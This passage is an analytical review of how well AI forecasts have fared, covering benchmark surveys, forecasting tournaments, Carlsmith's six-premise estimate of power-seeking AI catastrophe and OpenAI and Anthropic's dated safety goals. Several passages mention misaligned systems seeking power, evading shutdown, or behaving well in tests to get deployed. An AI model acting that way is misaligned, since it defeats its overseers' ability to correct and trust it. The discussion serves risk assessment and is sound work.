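Prieto's finding about benchmarks also held outside Metaculus. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and that the true score fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

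The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the same two groups on a larger scale. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

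By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
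| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters had to spread their probability over many possible values for the three test scores, so a low percentage on the actual result isn't a failure in itself. The direction of the error is more revealing, since all three scores were significantly higher than people had anticipated. The Olympiad forecast is easier to judge because an AI system either reaches gold level or doesn't. The experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, so both were badly wrong. Their log scores are further apart, at −2.5 and −3.8.

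The experts did better on all four, but the four tests were not independent. The same surge in large language models raised all the scores, so anyone who expected it in 2022 would have done well on all four.

Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring on average 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

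The participants were not sceptical about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

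An overall score can hide errors on the questions that matter most for AI. Someone who predicted no change would have scored as well as most participants across the whole tournament, but would have missed AI's Olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey were closer on benchmarks, partly because they had to look only a year ahead. Its 421 respondents were far from typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. They mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better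 and more cheaply than people.

Five of the 11 questions were about scores on benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 while people were still answering, which changed the starting point for three of them.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
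| SWE-bench Verified, software problems from real projects | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the result than a guess of no change on all five benchmarks. It was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but much too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Forecasters expected a rise of 27 points on Cybench and 35.5 on OSWorld, and the actual rises were 47 and 48.1. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted a rise from o3's score about 1.8 times as large as the actual one.

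Of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had argued from how hard the tasks seemed rather than from the trend in scores. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to optimise heavily for a test they liked to advertise, and noted that scores on a test tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly right and was slightly puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%.

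The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3's announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. These errors offset each other in the combined figure of 40%. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, in whose tests o3 scored at most 18.7%.

The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Some other strong models had not been tested, so the best available system may have been better than the forecasters predicted.

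Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did, which is very close to ideal, although the share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is weaker than the number of ranges makes it look. All 684 ranges were checked against only five outcomes, so one surprising result can make dozens of them wrong at once, as happened with about 39 on Cybench.

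Four other questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rates how dangerous its models are in several areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
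| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | – |

The average score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. These results show no forecasting skill, though three questions are too few to establish that the forecasters lacked it. Most of the error came from the question about the chemical and biological rating. Many respondents doubted, probably correctly, that a model could help an expert develop a truly new kind of threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with only basic training, and Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to have met that condition. The persuasion question had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

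The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

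Only 58% of the 80% confidence ranges for revenue contained the actual figure, so respondents were also overconfident. Even Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. The figure at the time of the survey was about 0.4%, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

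Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project and AI Digest have since run a similar survey for 2026.

### Forecasts that events overtook within months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a better record because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and published the first results in November 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Most of the panel's questions have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2100, so the accuracy results so far are early comparisons on individual questions rather than scores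 for a whole set.

The clearest comparison is on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the question will resolve at 33% or more and concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

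The experts' forecast did miss, but by less than it appears, as a reader's comment below the institute's post shows. The test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so a model's luck on three more could make a one-year forecast look five years off.

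The institute asked about a second measure in April and May 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median prediction for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

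On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this figure passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year ends, but the figure cannot fall before then unless METR revises its measurements.

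The superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts on this measure. They expected an AI system to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. Since the first survey in summer 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact more than the experts had. They may have learned from the misses of 2022, but the revisions don't show that their new forecasts are accurate.

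The panel also forecast harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. These forecasts may take decades to score.

On one of the panel's nearer-term questions, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models were already public and the criteria require a restriction on the release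 itself. The same order might have resolved the question Yes if it had been issued a few weeks earlier.

For cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 figure should be available long before 2030, but nobody will know until then which forecast to score.

### Capabilities, company decisions and safety

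The checks contain hundreds of resolved questions, some of them counted in more than one check, but hardly anything about alignment.

| Check | Resolved questions | What they measured | Number about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of July 2021 | 64 | AI progress on Metaculus | No separate count |
| Metaculus | 152 | Capabilities, hardware, funding, laws, company strategy, research fields, adoption, export bans | No separate count; alignment is not among the listed subjects |
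| Prieto | 69 | Benchmarks, computing power, papers, economic indicators | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament of 2022 | 38 | AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons, bioweapons | 0 |
| Epoch AI, AI Digest survey | 10 | Five benchmarks, three OpenAI risk ratings, revenue, public concern | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | None scored as a set | Early comparisons on two benchmarks | 0 |

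The model autonomy rating in the AI Digest survey comes closest. It concerns whether a model could do things like improve itself or avoid being shut down by its operators. A model could have these capabilities without ever using them against its developers' wishes, so a correct forecast that the rating would rise doesn't show whether alignment methods work.

All three resolved risk ratings also depended on a decision by OpenAI. To forecast them, respondents had to judge what the models could do, how the company would interpret its own rules, and whether it would want to report a higher risk. A forecaster who judged the models correctly could still get the rating wrong by misjudging the company. The Metaculus question on leading labs without a safety team similarly tested people's understanding of companies rather than of AI systems.

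Few forecasts of actual harm have come due. On Metaculus, the 5% forecast on unauthorised access had a Brier score of 0.0025, and the 1% forecast on an infrastructure disaster had a score of 0.0001. Those scores are excellent, but a 0% forecast would have had a perfect score of 0 on both questions. If the access question had run to the end of 2026 and resolved Yes, the same 5% forecast would have scored 0.90.

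## Do alignment research agendas state predictions that can be checked?

Prediction platforms and expert panels have produced hardly any resolved forecasts about alignment. Alignment researchers also publish reports and plans, some of which give probabilities or dates.

One of the most explicit predictions is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He divides the case for worrying about misaligned AI into six premises and gives each a probability. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

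The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In the table, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways nobody intended once in use.

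| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
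| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying them gives the chance that all six are:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This total leaves out some catastrophes. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total is also very sensitive to the inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high estimates for the premises.

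By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, multiplying the probabilities would have given only 9.9%, so he had probably become more worried about alignment or its consequences. Readers cannot tell from the new total which premise he had changed his mind about.

Splitting a claim into more premises can bias its estimated probability downward, because people may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, or may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This only weakly supports the original figure, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions.

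### Which premises could someone check before 2070?

Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Still, people could look for evidence on the first four long before 2070.

Premise 1 could come true soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. If a resolver decided that such a system met all three APS conditions, Carlsmith's 65% could be scored more than 40 years before the deadline, and its Brier score would be 0.12. The hardest condition to judge would be whether the system understood the value of power. Researchers can sooner test a narrower claim in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. The narrower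 claim is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

Evidence on premise 2 would come from what companies build and pay for. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI agents' computing a day at the company's public prices. That shows strong demand for systems that can carry out plans, but it doesn't settle the premise, because Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without being strategically aware.

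Premise 3 is harder to check because it compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, and there is no agreed unit for that difficulty. Researchers could measure the "alignment tax", the extra resources a safe method needs or the capability it loses compared with a riskier one. If companies could make their systems safe by giving up 1% of performance, premise 3 would look doubtful. But checking this would require a reliable way to tell which systems were safe, and a misaligned system might behave well during a test in order to be deployed.

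Premise 4 has the clearest threshold, a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The damage can be spread over many incidents, so a checker could keep a running total. The cause is harder to check. Damage counts only if the systems sought power because of problems with their objectives, which excludes ordinary software faults and criminals' use of AI. Carlsmith also expects a good number of smaller "warning shots" before any failure of this size. A trillion-dollar failure with no earlier incidents would confirm premise 4 but contradict that expectation.

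Little about the last two premises can be checked in advance. Observers could see whether people regain control after smaller failures, which would be some evidence about premise 5. Premise 6 depends on values as well as facts, so someone who thinks misaligned AI systems would create a good future could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

If APS systems are still impossible in 2070, only premise 1 can be scored, and Carlsmith's other five probabilities are annulled.

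### How far did reviewers disagree?

Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews of the report. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters for this, ten of them with expertise in AI. They first answered the questions alone, in September 2022, and then discussed them as a team. Other superforecasters added their estimates, and everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023.

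| Premise | Carlsmith | Range, answering alone | Median, answering alone | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 5% to 91.5% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 5% to 100% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 0.001% to 100% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0% to 70% | 13.5% | 5% |
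| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.1% to 100% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0% to 15% | 0.3% | 1% |

The ranges leave out a few answers that were not single numbers, including one forecaster's overall estimate of "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Multiplying their final medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar failures by 2070, not far below his 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether such failures would lead to an existential catastrophe. The implied probability is 38% from his figures and 2% from theirs.

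The first four premises are the easiest to check, but confirming all four would not settle the argument, because both sides would have given them a similar chance in advance. Evidence of how well people recover from serious failures could distinguish the two views, but nobody wants the failures needed to collect it.

Individual forecasters disagreed much more than the medians suggest. On premise 4, one gave 0.001% and another gave 100%. If the first three premises come true, at least one of these two forecasters will get a very poor log score.

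Scorers would also have to choose between a person's overall estimate and the product of their answers on the six premises. One of the AI experts gave answers that multiply to 0.007%, but put the overall chance at 5%. Another gave answers that multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall chance at 15%. They may have counted catastrophes that don't require all six premises, or they may have distrusted the multiplication. The forecasters' final overall median was also five times the product of their final medians for the premises, though a product of medians need not match any one person's view.

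### OpenAI's four-year plan for superintelligence

Carlsmith gave probabilities, most of which lack a good test, while AI companies more often give a date with no probability attached. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

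OpenAI said it was optimistic about this "incredibly ambitious" goal but gave no probability of success. It did set a test in a footnote, requiring a solution to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Letting outsiders judge is a good start, but OpenAI didn't say who belonged to this community or how many of them it had to convince.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, ten months into the four-year plan. The deadline has not passed, and other teams could in theory still meet the goal. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would claim to have met it by the end of June 2027.

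The plan also included a promise that looked easier to check, in which OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to superintelligence alignment over the four years. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. But OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to work on it, so it could count other teams' work towards the 20%. Only OpenAI has the full records. An annual figure from an outside auditor would have prevented this dispute.

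### Anthropic's aim for interpretability

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, sets a goal for 2027 that is even harder to judge. VentureBeat quotes the goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei gave no probability of reaching it, and the quoted wording does not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". The date is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

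"Most" is especially hard to check because it requires a count of all the problems, including those that nobody has found. One alternative is to train models with deliberate flaws and count how many a team can detect from the models' internal activity. OpenAI's superalignment plan included a test of this kind. If an independent group planted 20 flaws and Anthropic's researchers found 18, the aim would have a measurable result, but its relevance would depend on whether the planted flaws resembled the ones that arise by accident.

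The 2027 aim may also be more optimistic than Amodei's own expectations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites him as projecting that it could take 5–10 years to understand the inside of models reliably, which means 2030 to 2035 if counted from 2025. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a method might detect most problems without providing a full understanding. But anyone who scores the 2027 aim as his forecast could be scoring him on something he didn't expect.

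### OpenAI's automated research intern

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two more dates in October 2025. He said the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern, which would significantly accelerate human research, by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction", though a planned date is closer to a goal than a prediction.

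On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't require research to speed up and sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes one such task in ten could arguably meet it.

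OpenAI did publish useful evidence. Its agents became more successful at researchers' tasks between January and July, judging by an AI classifier that looked for tasks with a known outcome. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successful attempts still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes this as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

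OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result. The claim may well be true, but an outside resolver would have needed a set of tasks and a pass mark in October 2025. The 2028 goal has the same problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company wants to have a true automated AI researcher by then "and define what that means". OpenAI could fix much of the problem by publishing the definition well before the deadline.

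### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap comes closer to a proper prediction log. It has target dates, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves earlier wording, the company's confidence in some goals and its verdicts, so readers can see how the goals have changed. Outside copies would be useful because Anthropic hosts this archive itself.

Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is the best example of a checkable prediction. The company already paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' combined abilities by January 2027, using an automated method if necessary. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and planned to compare its findings with theirs in a report.

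In October Anthropic announced that it had succeeded. It had compared its automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of filters, which gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the human submissions set a definite standard. An outside resolver with access to the submissions could repeat the comparison.

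Anthropic had more difficulty with its alignment goal. It aimed by 1 October 2026 to check its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. By the same date, it aimed to assess its models' behaviour, use interpretability in those assessments and thoroughly test its own arguments that the models were aligned. It had high confidence in some parts of the goal and moderate confidence in others.

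On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the public document up to date, used interpretability in its assessments, and tested its alignment arguments, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked a sample of training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. A strict resolver would probably mark some parts as met and the thorough testing as missed. The label "retired" doesn't show either result, although Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the shortfall.

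The roadmap no longer has a dated alignment goal. Anthropic says it is thinking about which goals would be most effective and plans to keep the public version current in the meantime.

The archive also shows why the version of a goal matters. One security project had a first-phase deadline of 15 May 2026. Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to free staff and resources for other security work. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the project's substantive aims, though it had given little attention to the physical security controls in the original description. The project could be called a success under the May version of the goal, but it was late under the April version.

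Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap contains "public goals" but not "commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of the Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, but none on external review of the roadmap.

Anthropic's roadmap contains something close to a forecast. The company expects to have accomplished most of its listed goals by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams. It gives no probability, but someone could check the forecast then by counting the completed goals.

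### Ten dated aims

The table compares ten dated aims from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six are roadmap goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or retired, and the other four are the companies' aims for superintelligence, interpretability and automated research.

| Aim | Deadline | Stated confidence | Measure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | "Optimistic" | Convincing the research community | Team disbanded |
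| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | None | Well-defined tasks, some taking a person a few days | Declared met |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | Left for OpenAI to define | Open |
| Anthropic: detect most model problems with interpretability | 2027 | None | None | Open |
| Anthropic: start long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | One to three projects begun | Declared met |
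| Anthropic: report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished report | Declared met |
| Anthropic: policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Publication | Declared met |
| Anthropic: first results from two security projects | 30 September 2026, partly moved from 15 May | None | An inventory and a prototype | "Broadly achieved" |
| Anthropic: check training and behaviour against the Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High or moderate, depending on the part | Several checks and published findings | Retired |
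| Anthropic: better red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Matching or beating outside participants | Declared met |

None of the ten has a numerical probability or names an outside person or body to decide the result. "Moderate confidence" might mean 50% or 70%. For the red-teaming goal, 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and 70% gives 0.09.

The three aims closest to alignment are OpenAI's superintelligence goal, Anthropic's interpretability aim and the retired goal about the Constitution. None has clearly succeeded so far, though two are not due until 2027. The companies consider six of the other seven aims at least broadly met, and the seventh is not due until 2028. This fits the pattern on forecasting platforms, where questions about what companies do are easier to resolve than questions about whether alignment works.

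Ten aims from two companies are a small sample, and it includes only aims with dates. It can't show how often research agendas contain predictions, and it may not represent the plans of universities, non-profit groups or government institutes. A broader sample would need to include agendas with no dates.

### Should research agendas contain probabilities?

One objection is that a figure like "5%" may lead readers to assume the estimate is more precise than it is. Carlsmith himself said his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

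He replies that a rough number communicates more than a phrase like "significant risk" and helps people disagree productively. The superforecasters' reviews support him, because without numbers nobody could have seen that the two sides roughly agreed about the chance of trillion-dollar failures but disagreed about what would follow. Giving a range of 1% to 10% would have been more honest than giving a single figure, and just as useful for comparing their views.

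He also warns that very precise premises can leave out relevant scenarios. For example, the trillion-dollar threshold would miss a system that gained power quietly without doing much damage first. An agenda can reduce this problem by using several measures of the same danger, although each takes effort to write and resolve.

A second objection is that people who expect to be scored will choose easy targets. Some of Anthropic's goals already raise this suspicion. One is to publish, by January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one, so Anthropic can miss the goal only by publishing neither.

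Stating probabilities can make it less embarrassing for a team to miss difficult goals. A team that gives ten ambitious projects a 30% chance each and completes three has forecast well, even though it failed seven times. But its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.21, while a team with ten trivial goals at 99% could score almost zero. Funders who rewarded the lower score would encourage trivial goals. They would do better to check each team's calibration and compare its forecasts with outsiders' forecasts for the same projects.

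Outside forecasters can also help when a team has reasons not to publish honest odds. OpenAI used its superalignment announcement to recruit researchers, and giving the plan a 10% chance of working might have discouraged some of them. A team can also make its own pessimistic forecast come true by giving up. Metaculus forecasters have no staff to recruit and much less influence over the result.

The third objection, that nobody can predict exploratory research, is a good reason to let teams abandon goals but a weaker reason to avoid forecasts. OpenAI expected its alignment priorities to "evolve substantially", and a fixed target could keep a team working on an idea after it had stopped looking promising. But a team can record that it expects an approach to work and later explain why it stopped. Anthropic described its red-teaming goal as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict,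 and still stated its confidence and specified a test.

Teams can also predict the results of individual experiments, which is easier than predicting a breakthrough. For example, before Anthropic checked its training data against Claude's Constitution, its researchers could have recorded the probability that the check would find a problem their existing reviews had missed. It found none. If they had put the probability at 60%, the result should have made them more confident in those reviews or less confident in the new check. At 5%, they would have learned very little from the result, and they might have decided in advance that the check wasn't worth running.

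## What happened to dated prediction posts and public bets?

Individual researchers and commentators also publish dated predictions about AI, mostly on blogs and social media, and a few bet on the result. Most of these predictions include neither a probability nor resolution criteria, so anyone who checks one later has to decide what it meant before judging whether it came true.

### A story written in 2021

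Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, one of the most discussed of these posts, is a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published it on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote each year on the assumption that his account of the earlier years had come true. He gave no probabilities for the story's events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, but challenged critics to produce a more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021 in similar detail.

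Three later reviews cover most of the main claims in Kokotajlo's story. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for 2022 to 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists a few events that Kokotajlo mistimed or got wrong. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
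|---|---|---|
| Revenue can repay training costs within about a year | 2023 | About on time |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Came sooner, in late 2022 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Came sooner, in late 2022 |
| Developers make models run for longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | About on time |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | On time |
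| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Exceeded; Kokotajlo says billions |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Did not happen |
| Excitement fades and chatbots gain few new users | 2024 | Did not happen |
| Assistants play video games with their users | 2026 | Did not catch on |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | 2024–2026 | Mostly did not happen |

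Kokotajlo was best at predicting what language models would do next. He foresaw that developers would let them write notes to themselves before answering, and would then combine several models so that one could check another's work. He was worse at predicting how people and industries would respond. He was also sometimes right about an event but wrong about its cause. For example, he expected capable AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers mostly used exercises in mathematics, coding and web research.

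In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, an outside grader found 35 claims about 2022–2024 and marked 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post's totals row lists 8 and 6 for the last two, which doesn't match its yearly figures.) Accuracy fell each year, from 7 of 9 claims correct for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition, though some claims, such as "the hype is building", were hard to judge any other way.

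Even the more technical claims left room for disagreement. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The outside grader counted this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as wrong because companies did train some bigger models. Both verdicts are defensible, since he never said how much bigger counted as "substantially".

He told Collier that he had "basically missed this" in his prediction about propaganda, but he also thought it possible that AI propaganda was as widespread as he had predicted and that nobody had noticed. If that is possible, the original claim needed a measure that could have shown it was false, such as the share of political posts written by AI. He also said he thought he had been too optimistic about chip factories, but had not given enough numbers to judge by how much.

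The story contains less about alignment. In its 2024, AI systems make obvious mistakes but don't deceive people cleverly. In the story's 2025, researchers set up situations where a model could gain from treachery, and the results are so inconsistent that people can use them to support almost any conclusion. Collier and Kokotajlo agree that such experiments and arguments were common in the real 2025. Kokotajlo deserves some credit for this, although a prediction that evidence will be confusing is hard to get wrong.

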